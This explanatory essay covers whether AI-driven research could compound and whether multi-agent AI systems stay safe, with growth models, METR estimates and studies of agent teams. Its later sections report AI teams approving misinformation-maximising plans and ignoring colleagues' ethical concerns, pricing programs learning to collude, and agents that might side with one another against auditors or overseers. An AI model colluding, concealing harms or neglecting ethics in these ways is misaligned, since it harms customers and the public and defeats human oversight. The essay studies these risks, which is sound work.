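AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and running more researchers leaves fewer chips for experiments. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, discusses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt that allows for this:

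speed of research = (speed of researchers)^0.55 × (computation)^0.45

If the researchers become ten times as fast but computation stays the same, research goes only 3.5 times as fast. With λ at 0.5, it takes a hundred times as many researchers to do ten times as much useful work, so that larger workforce would also make research only 3.5 times as fast.

People often reply, correctly, that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. Past progress also benefited from this effect, so an estimate of β from past progress already includes it, and adding it separately would count it twice.

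A better reply is that the stock of chips is growing. Kwa estimates that computation grows about threefold a year, which by itself makes research 1.6 times as fast each year. If computation grew eightfold in two years while researchers became 3.5 times as fast, research would become about five times as fast. So the shortage of chips is a stronger objection to an explosion driven by software alone than to rapid progress in general.

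Researchers might also make better use of the chips they have. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) cites AI researcher Sholto Douglas's argument that people could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier. Many researchers had already seen the value of attention, one of the transformer's main components. If people often overlook good combinations of known ideas, a more thorough search could speed up progress without more chips.

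### What current numbers imply

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a common way to estimate whether growth would speed up:

*r* = growth rate of software efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

In the simple model, when progress is steady, the extra research just offsets the extra difficulty, so *r* equals λ/β. If the supply of chips is fixed, growth speeds up when *r* is above 1. For example, if efficiency triples each year while the number of researchers doubles, *r* is ln 3 / ln 2, or about 1.6.

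That calculation leaves out the computation for experiments. To include it, we can combine Greenblatt's exponents with yearly growth rates. Computation triples, as Kwa estimates, and suppose that the number of human researchers doubles. If progress has been steady, then:

β = (0.55 × λ × ln 2 + 0.45 × ln 3) / ln(yearly gain in efficiency)

Once AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips, growth speeds up if β is below 0.55 × λ. For that to happen, efficiency would need to have been growing about fivefold a year if nothing is lost by working in parallel (λ = 1), or about twelvefold a year if λ is 0.5.

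Genewein and colleagues use a cautious estimate that efficiency improves threefold a year, and cite a newer estimate of sixfold. Davidson mentions rumours of tenfold. With these figures, growth would speed up only if the gains are at the higher end and researchers lose little by working in parallel. The calculation is rough, and a different guess about hiring would move the thresholds, but it shows that the result depends heavily on λ.

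The measured gains may also be too high. Some methods help large models much more than small ones. In Davidson's hypothetical example, a method makes training 1.1 times as efficient at a small scale and 4 times as efficient at a large one. If a laboratory discovers the method and then trains with far more computation, the method will seem to have contributed a fourfold gain, although it would have contributed much less on a fixed stock of chips.

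Davidson suggests testing the new methods with the previous year's computation. In another made-up example, this reduces the measured gain from about threefold to 2.5-fold. Davidson thinks the correction is probably small, given how companies are likely to measure progress. That seems reasonable, but the estimates are so close to the threshold that a small correction could change the answer.

### Thorstad's objection

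Genewein and colleagues, citing the philosopher David Thorstad, note that sustained hyperbolic growth is a strong assumption. In the model, λ has to exceed β when AI takes over the research and stay above it through repeated doublings, but ideas may get harder to find at an increasing rate.

Suppose that λ is 0.6 and β starts at 0.4, as in the first row of the table, but β rises by 0.02 with each doubling of efficiency. After ten doublings, β equals λ and growth stops accelerating. By then the software is about a thousand times as efficient, but the growth rate has only about doubled. With a constant β, the growth rate would have quadrupled and would still be rising. A community can therefore meet the condition for an explosion at first without ever growing in a way that most people would call an explosion.

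Genewein and colleagues accept that growth in finite systems normally follows an S-shaped curve, slowing long before it becomes infinite, but they argue that nobody knows where the slowdown would begin for AI research. An explosion that stopped after a millionfold improvement would also follow an S-shaped curve, and the eventual slowdown would do little to help people living through it.

The reply is correct, but the burden of proof is still on those who predict a vast acceleration, as Thorstad argues. They need evidence about how β behaves over many doublings, and the past decade provides it for only some of those doublings.

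### Which improvements need more than one agent

Genewein and colleagues distinguish three kinds of recursive improvement, which come from design, accumulated data and division of labour. The three differ in how much they require from a group.

Improvement through design is closest to Good's argument. An AI system finds a better architecture or training method, and its successor uses it to find another. In principle, one system could do this alone. Others may help by testing its proposals, but the argument doesn't require them.

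Improvement through data happens when AI systems produce material that makes the next model better. For example, a model might attempt a million programming problems, and the solutions that pass their tests are added to the training data. Its successor can then solve harder problems and produce better data. Genewein and colleagues think something like this is plausibly already happening with reasoning models. Many copies can collect the data faster than one, and they only need to pool their results, without communicating with one another.

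Only division of labour needs real interaction among the agents. If one group designs experiments, another runs them and a third checks the results, each can get better at its own job, and the time they save can be used to run more specialists. For improvement to compound, specialization has to save more time than coordinating the extra agents takes. In the experiments on teams at equal computation, this was true for some tasks but not others.

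Better data may matter more to AI progress than the usual picture of a machine redesigning itself suggests. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) describes a study that compared training data and model architectures from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, than better architectures did. The main improvements were better filtering and better synthetic data, which machine-learning researchers can work on without expertise in other fields. If so, a population of AI researchers could make much progress by sharing data, without working as a team.

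### The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky

If improvement compounds, the gains could stay in one system or spread through an economy. The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for years about which was more likely, including at a 2011 debate hosted by the trading firm Jane Street (mentioned in Patel 2026, *Noam Brown*).

Hanson expected many firms to improve AI through many small advances, which they would copy from one another or trade. The whole economy might then grow much faster without any one project taking over. Yudkowsky thought one project could pull ahead of the others, because an AI that improves its own design can immediately use each improvement to make the next one.

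The growth model helps show what they disagreed about. Suppose two laboratories start with different levels of efficiency and share nothing. If λ is greater than β, the leader grows faster and the gap widens. If λ is less than β, the leader grows more slowly in percentage terms and the follower catches up. Leaks narrow the gap in both cases. Yudkowsky's outcome therefore requires both strong returns to research and good secrecy.

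Neither man described the present industry very well. Hanson was right that no small project would build a machine that outpaced the rest of the world. Several large companies compete, and each needs enormous computing infrastructure. Ideas move between them, partly because people who change jobs take much of what they know with them. In August 2026, Axios reported that Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean and several other researchers were leaving to found Discovery Loop, which plans to use an automated research system, first to improve its own AI.

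The leading company has also changed. The blogger nostalgebraist writes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and its models pulled ahead. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar amount in late 2025, and its models then caught up.

However, a few companies now keep important gains to themselves, as Yudkowsky's side would expect. They use stronger models internally than the ones they sell. When METR studied Anthropic's research in 2026, the company removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

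So far, a laboratory that made a gain has held only a temporary lead, because the gain spread and others caught up. That could change if AI systems did most of the research, since staff can leave and take what they know with them, while a company can keep a model on its own computers.

### How much AI already speeds up AI research

METR's study is the most direct evidence about the loop. A small team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on models, staff and computation. The team concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, on an index combining many benchmarks, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% interval of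 1.5 to 2.8.

Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the data, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain the change, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If that share applies to the extra 0.9, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast.

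Kwa had reached a similar figure in July by a different method. Anthropic's contributors were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, a standard economic model implies that each researcher gets √8, or 2.8, times as much done. By Greenblatt's formula, research then goes 1.8 times as fast. Kwa warns that AI may write longer code than people do, and that some of the new code may be barely useful. The two figures are close, but both are uncertain enough that this may be partly luck.

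Nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's acceleration may have had the same cause as OpenAI's in 2024. Most people credited OpenAI's acceleration to reasoning models, because AI agents were not yet good enough to help much with research. Epoch AI found that reasoning models seemed to account for the faster progress on three of the four measures it examined.

METR partly agrees, because it thinks other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. Its case for AI's role today rests partly on evidence that isn't public. Eight times as much code has very likely had some effect on research, but the share due to AI could be well below 80%.

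Moreover, improvement compounds only if each step leads to another, and a doubled pace is a single step. Much of the present growth in AI labour comes from spending. Patel reports that the heaviest 10% of AI users among OpenAI's researchers went from about $1,000 of AI use a day to over $7,000 in one summer. In the model, the number of AI researchers grows because better software makes them cheaper to run. A company can also buy more of them, but only while it has the money and the chips.

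AI is nevertheless taking over more of the work. Patel cites Anthropic's figures, in which Claude "leads" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% six months earlier. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published in December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer writes that better algorithms have contributed most to the growth of model capabilities in recent years (Kaplan, 2026). Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some of the best, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. This strengthens the case that research matters more than larger training runs. It also supports the compounding argument, because better algorithms are what a population of AI researchers would produce. But Kaplan still calls computation perhaps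 the most important resource for AI research, as we would expect if experiments are a bottleneck.

Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports a METR estimate that, since the start of 2026, OpenAI's models have improved at predicting text four to ten times as fast as they did in 2022–2025. Progress in their measured capabilities sped up much less. Researchers disagree about why, but the gap is a reason not to treat *A* as a measure of intelligence, since software can become much more efficient while the resulting models become only somewhat more capable.

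### Can AI researchers supply new ideas?

In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own research and office work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that no model did any task to the standard the organisation expects of its employees. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 did best, averaging 82% against that standard, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

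These habits would do more harm in a population than in one assistant. If a thousand copies propose the same forty ideas, the laboratory gets only forty distinct ideas from a thousand researchers, so λ is low. If the copies also review one another's work and favour proposals that resemble their own, they will reject some of the best ones. Shared errors limited the gain from voting in the same way. A laboratory can reduce the problem by testing proposals in experiments instead of having other copies judge them, but experiments use the scarce chips.

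Patel argues that AI research may need less originality than people think. Mathematicians want new concepts and theories, whereas AI laboratories mainly want methods that work. Persistence and wide knowledge of neighbouring fields are enough to find many such methods, and current models are strong in both. On this view, AI could do more for AI research than its progress in mathematics suggests.

Whether improvement would compound depends on how well AI researchers can check their results. Cindy Wu, whose objection Patel discusses, says the hard part is defining a measure of progress that a model cannot satisfy by cheating. Patel replies that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen and how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. The first is easy to compute and has guided pretraining for years. But as OpenAI's figures show, a model can improve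 quickly on it without a matching gain in capabilities. AI researchers could therefore make rapid progress on this measure while the capabilities people want improve much more slowly.

### Forecasts by Patel, Kokotajlo and Erdil

In November 2026 Patel forecast that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. Automated research would then produce so much progress in one year that AI would match the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, Patel had expected superintelligence to take at least most of a decade. The speed of progress in mathematics was an important reason for the change.

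In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gives a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gives it about a 20% chance.

Erdil says they differ mainly in how much they believe in an improvement loop that runs on a fixed pool of chips and roughly fixed data. The loop would have to continue through many orders of magnitude to fit something like ten years of progress into six months, and he doesn't think the evidence justifies much confidence that it would. In the model's terms, he doubts that λ stays above β for long enough.

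His median date for full automation is 2040. But he expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games store, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

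## Does safe behaviour by each agent make the group safe?

Developers mostly test AI models one at a time, but a population of AI researchers would act together, like any other group of agents. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that a group can be unsafe even if every member has passed its own tests, and that making each system more capable will not fix this.

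### From a fixed world to a game

Trivedi and colleagues call an approach to AI "solipsistic" if it assumes that the world does not react. Developers who take this approach expect the environment to stay the same after release, whatever their system does, and they try to predict other agents without considering how those agents will respond. Much current practice fits this description. A language model learns from text that people have already written, and a benchmark's questions stay the same however good the model becomes at answering them.

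One hypothetical example is set on a Friday evening in San Francisco in 2027. Three competing AI reservation systems make phantom bookings to secure tables for their own users. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, and pricing algorithms raise prices because demand looks high. Fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables and hundreds of people cannot get dinner, even though every system has done what its designers asked.

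The mathematics of reinforcement learning usually starts from a fixed probability, P(s′ | s, a), that action *a* in situation *s* leads to situation *s′*. After release, people and other programs notice the system's policy, π, and adapt to it, so the probability becomes P(s′ | s, a, π). The environment has turned into a game with other players. This opens a gap between testing and deployment:

gap = performance on historical data − performance after release

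Suppose a restaurant puts cancelled tables back on sale at 5 p.m., and an assistant asking at exactly that time would have got a table on 90% of last year's evenings. If ten assistants for every table learn to do this, each succeeds about 10% of the time, which is 80 percentage points below last year's rate. Trivedi and colleagues call such optimisation "self-undermining", because the harder a system exploits an old pattern, the sooner others react and destroy the pattern.

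A more capable system might foresee these reactions. Trivedi and colleagues reply that there is no historical data on how people will respond to a system that has never existed, and that people also respond to the predictions themselves. Financial models have improved for decades without producing reliable long-range forecasts, because traders act on the forecasts. This is a good reason to doubt that AI will ever predict everyone's reactions, but a system doesn't need to predict them all to foresee that phantom bookings will lead to overbooking. Developers can also let a system practise against opponents that adapt, as AlphaGo Zero did by playing against itself. Trivedi and colleagues want much more testing against such opponents, which they say is still marginal in the development of the leading models.

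They also argue that even an AI that foresaw every consequence would lack legitimacy if it settled people's reasonable disagreements about values for them. People who cannot challenge a decision may refuse to go along with it.

### How two sensible agents reach a bad outcome

Game theorists call an outcome an equilibrium if no player can do better by changing only their own choice. A game can have several equilibria, some much better than others. Suppose two assistants, A and B, each need a restaurant table for their user. Each can book one table, or hold three and cancel two at the last minute. In the payoff table, the first number is the benefit to A's user and the second is the benefit to B's.

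| | B books one | B holds three |
|---|---|---|
| **A books one** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A holds three** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If two users' assistants each book one table, the restaurants know how many guests to expect, and both users get a good table. An assistant that holds three tables has to pay deposits, but it leaves nothing for a rival that books only one. If both assistants hold three, the restaurants overbook and both users have a worse evening.

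Both booking one is an equilibrium, because an assistant that switched would get 3 instead of 4. Both holding three is also an equilibrium, because an assistant that switched would get 0 instead of 2. If A thinks that B will book one with probability *p*, it can expect:

- from booking one: 4*p*
- from holding three: 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*

Booking one is better only if *p* is above two thirds. If each assistant thinks the other is equally likely to book one or hold three, it expects 2 from booking one and 2.5 from holding three. So both hold three and get 2 each, half of what they would have got if both had booked one. Neither wanted to harm anyone, and each served its user sensibly given what it believed. The result also confirms each assistant's low expectations, so neither has a reason to behave differently next time.

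In a larger population, one new product can change which choice is better. Suppose that assistants meet at random and that 80% of them book one table, so booking one is better. A company then releases an assistant trained in a city where holding tables was normal, and it replaces a fifth of the existing assistants at random. The share that book one falls to 64%, just below the two thirds needed to keep that choice better, so those assistants now have a reason to switch. After they switch, the city ends up with 2 points per user instead of 4. Trivedi and colleagues call the possible loss from such a shift "equilibrium selection risk".

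The paper defines "cooperation" as the process by which a society settles on good equilibria and avoids bad ones, which can include competition. No system can be cooperative by itself in this sense, so the paper's title is partly true by definition. The booking game supports the more useful claim that testing an assistant alone doesn't show which equilibrium its release will lead to. In the game, restaurants could remove the bad equilibrium by charging more than 2 points for holding extra tables, because booking one table would then be best whatever the other assistant did.

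### Pricing programs that learned to collude

Economists have found a similar problem in simulated markets. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues had two simple learning programs set prices for competing products. In each round, each program chose one of 15 prices and saw its profit. It remembered only the two prices from the previous round. For each possible pair of previous prices, it kept a running estimate of how much each of the 15 prices would earn in the long run. It chose at random at first, then increasingly chose the price with the highest estimate.

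Calvano and colleagues measured collusion as follows:

profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

On a scale where 0 is the profit under normal competition and 1 is the profit if the firms act as a single monopoly, the programs reached between 0.7 and 0.9, depending on how they learned. Nobody had told them to collude, and they could not send each other messages, but they had learned to punish price cuts. If one program lowered its price, the other did the same for a while, and then both gradually returned to high prices, which made undercutting unprofitable. Programs with no memory could not punish price cuts, and their prices stayed close to the competitive level.

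A regulator who tested one program against a rival with a fixed price would have found nothing wrong, because the program would have looked for the most profitable price in response. The high prices depended on two programs responding to each other. The case also shows that agents can harm society without undermining themselves, since each program's profits rose as the other adapted, while customers paid higher prices.

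The programs learned slowly, typically taking about 850,000 rounds to settle. At one price change a minute, that is more than a year and a half, although prices began to rise much earlier. Newer systems may learn faster. Trivedi and colleagues cite experiments by Fish and others in which pricing agents built on language models also arrived at high prices without instructions to collude.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts such failures by what the agents want and whether people want them to cooperate. The table adds an example of each kind.

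| Failure | Situation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Agents share a goal but get in each other's way | Sixteen copies of Claude overwrote one another's fixes to the same compiler bug |
| Conflict | Agents with different goals fail to cooperate | Booking assistants hold tables they don't need |
| Collusion | Agents cooperate where people want competition | Pricing programs keep prices high |

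Hammond and colleagues point out that even agents perfectly aligned with their users could come into conflict, because users want different things. They also warn that small errors can build up in a network. If a report passes through ten agents and each has a 2% chance of introducing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake is about 18%. A group may also have a dangerous ability that none of its members has, so testing each member alone would miss it.

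### Teams that behave worse than a single agent

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of whether safety carries over from one agent to a team. The researchers, mostly at Anthropic, gave the same 12 tasks to single agents and to teams running on the same model. Ten tasks asked for a business proposal, each modelled on a real case in which a US federal agency had acted against a company. For example, one asked how a regional bank could increase its profits, which Countrywide Financial had done through discriminatory lending. The other two were programming tasks. One was to recommend news articles when false stories attracted more views, and the other was to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis on a limited budget.

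With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better than single agents on the business goals and worse on ethics. Another model scored the ethics of each proposal from 1 to 7, based on how well it followed the principles that Anthropic publishes for Claude. The teams' proposals scored 2.92 points lower on average, partly because single agents refused more often and a refusal counted as perfectly ethical. Without the refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points. Human raters who did not know which proposals came from teams also judged the teams' proposals less ethical.

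Records of the teams' work suggest two causes. First, managers split the work into narrow tasks, and agents that handled only financial projections or web searches did not think about ethics. Second, when agents with a broader view raised concerns, the others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. Reviewers did not help much. In one run, an agent approved a plan that maximised misinformation, although it had written a more balanced program.

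The single agents had also imagined a discussion among members of a consulting firm before writing their proposals, so having several voices probably didn't make the teams do worse. A more likely cause is that no team member had to consider the whole problem.

A newer model, Opus 4.5, closed most of the gap on two of the three kinds of task. The table shows how much lower the teams' ethics scores were, on a scale from 0 to 1.

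| Task | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Business proposals | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendations | 0.142 | 0.142 |

On the news task, the newer model made single agents and teams more careful by the same amount, so the gap between them remained. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap with two OpenAI models, although one of them scored poorly on ethics both alone and in a team. So teams do not always behave worse than their members, and better training of each model can greatly improve the group's behaviour. But a developer cannot know whether it has done so without testing the group.

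### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how harms of this kind could add up to a catastrophe even if no AI ever seized power or became a singleton. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures now serve human interests fairly well.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because these systems need human work and thought.
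3. As AI replaces this work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where the systems already reward things that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Losses in one system spread to the others, for example when companies use their wealth to shape laws.
6. People could finally lose the power to influence their future, or even to meet their basic needs.

About 60% of US national income goes to workers, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Companies make what people want largely because people earn money by working. Governments also depend on workers for taxes. A state funded mainly by taxes from AI companies would have less reason to care what its citizens thought.

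The process could look like prosperity. If the economy grew tenfold while people's total income doubled, everyone might be better off, but people's share of income would fall to a fifth of its previous level. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. The disempowerment would become absolute if AI businesses outbid people for land and energy until many could not afford necessities.

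Companies would have trouble stopping this on their own. In the booking game, an assistant that trusts the others to book one table has no reason to hold three. But a company that lets AI make decisions without waiting for human approval may gain an advantage even if all its rivals keep humans in charge, so trust is not enough and somebody has to enforce a rule.

The third step is open to doubt. Pensioners do little paid work, yet many governments treat them well because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that those governments still depend on people who work, and that nobody has seen a state that does not need its people's labour. This is a fair reply, but it also means the prediction rests on little direct evidence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that these scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. If AI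 never became able to replace most human work, people would keep much of their influence.

If the argument is right, people as a whole could lose control even if each company's AI were aligned with that company.

### Roles and rules for agents

One response, which Evans and colleagues call "institutional alignment", is to design the institutions in which agents work. They compare the usual way of training models, in which people rate a model's answers, to a parent correcting a child, and doubt that it can work for billions of agents. Human societies also rely on roles, as in a court, where the judge, attorneys and jury have defined duties, whoever fills those roles. AI agents could have roles too. A labour department's AI could audit a company's hiring software for discrimination, and a court's AI could check a government agency's risk assessments.

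Giving an agent the role of reviewer is not enough by itself. In the teams that Shen and colleagues studied, reviewers approved bad work, and adding simple review steps did not solve the problem. An outside auditor with its own instructions and the power to block a decision would have less reason to go along with the team, but researchers have not yet shown that this works.

Trivedi and colleagues argue that competition favours cooperation only when partners meet repeatedly, recognise each other and can punish cheats, whereas AI agents often deal with each other anonymously or through intermediaries. Competition may therefore fail to solve the problem, even though some people expect users to abandon AI systems that don't cooperate.

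Tomašev and colleagues, who proposed the patchwork hypothesis, want to create these conditions in markets for AI agents. They propose four layers of safeguards:

| Layer | Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Make harmful behaviour costly and limit its effects | Verified identities, deposits, automatic halts |
| Safety of each agent | Keep unreliable agents out | Alignment training, resistance to manipulation, a way to stop the agent |
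| Monitoring | Notice new problems | Risk indicators, independent human overseers |
| Regulation | Provide outside authority | Legal liability, insurance, limits on concentrated power |

Every agent would have an unforgeable identity traceable to a legal owner. An agent would pay a deposit before taking on a high-stakes task and lose it if an independent AI overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently. An agent that filled a shared database with repetitive material would pay a higher fee, because it would make searching harder for everyone. Stopping an agent would also have to stop any work it had delegated to others.

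Tomašev and colleagues use four layers of safeguards because they expect each to fail sometimes. The benefit depends almost entirely on how different the layers are. If each layer missed 10% of harmful actions and the layers failed independently, one in 10,000 harmful actions would get past all four. But if 1% of harmful actions exploited a weakness that all four shared, slightly more than one in 100 would get through.

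A practical argument for this approach is that transactions between agents are easier to inspect than the reasoning inside a model. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) adds that people can choose the rules for how agents interact. It proposes producing harmful group behaviour in simulations to learn which conditions lead to it.

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. Agents might make more decisions than human overseers could check. Safety checks also take time and money, so careless agents might drive out careful ones unless customers would pay more for certified safety. The central registries and controls would be a target, since anyone who captured them could switch off the safeguards or use them against others.

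### Would one well-aligned system be safer?

Critics of the multi-agent approach argue that it creates more ways for things to go wrong. Agents can race, collude or deadlock, and nobody understands such systems well. It might be easier to make one system safe and rely on that.

Trivedi and colleagues reply that this compares an ideal single system with a badly designed group. The single system would still have to deal with people, institutions and other programs after release. If its developers made a subtle mistake, no other system would be able to correct it. The reply is convincing for a world with several powerful AI systems. If one system outclassed all the others, most conflicts between AI agents would disappear, but an undetected flaw in it would then do the most damage.

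### Agents that cooperate against people

A more serious objection is that AI systems might cooperate too well. Institutional alignment needs agents that check one another, but they could side with one another instead. The trust that would help two booking assistants reach the good equilibrium would also help two pricing programs keep prices high. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* discusses the same danger for a safety method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question. The method works only if they are real opponents, because if they pursue a shared goal, the person judging the debate can't rely on either to expose the other's errors.

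There are signs that agents will make sacrifices for a group. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes agents that divided up work, shared discoveries and sometimes risked their own results to gain information for the others. That is useful in a research team but would be dangerous among auditors who were supposed to report one another.

Copies make this problem worse. Suppose that 20 agents learn of a harmful plan and that each has a 10% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is about 88% if they decide independently, but only 10% if they are copies that always decide alike. Copies would also share any flaw that led them to miss the harm.

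Drexler's remedy of using systems that differ from one another should help. *Xeno-Interpretability* cites work by Okawa in which variety among debating agents kept them from sliding into a shared bias. Adding participants can also help. In the pricing experiments, collusion weakened as the number of competitors grew, but remained substantial with three or four. But models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so 88% is too optimistic even for a varied group.

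### A member stronger than the institution

Laws and courts can restrain people partly because no person is stronger than everyone else combined. An AI system with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore a fine, a lost deposit or a court order. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose to limit how much computing power and influence any agent or group can gather, and to isolate agents whose abilities suddenly jump. These measures have to work before a system becomes too strong for anyone to enforce them.

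Trivedi and colleagues answer critics who think existing laws are enough by arguing that a capable system can search for gaps in the rules faster than regulators can close them. The same argument would apply to the new institutions they recommend.

Evans and colleagues propose giving regulators their own AI systems, which could make regulators more evenly matched with the systems they supervise. This works only while the regulators' systems are about as capable as the supervised ones. That seems achievable as long as several companies have similar capabilities and advances spread between them. It would be much harder if one company's improvements compounded and it kept its best models to itself. Everyone else's safety would then depend mainly on the goals of that company's systems and the people who controlled them, so aligning individual systems would matter even more.
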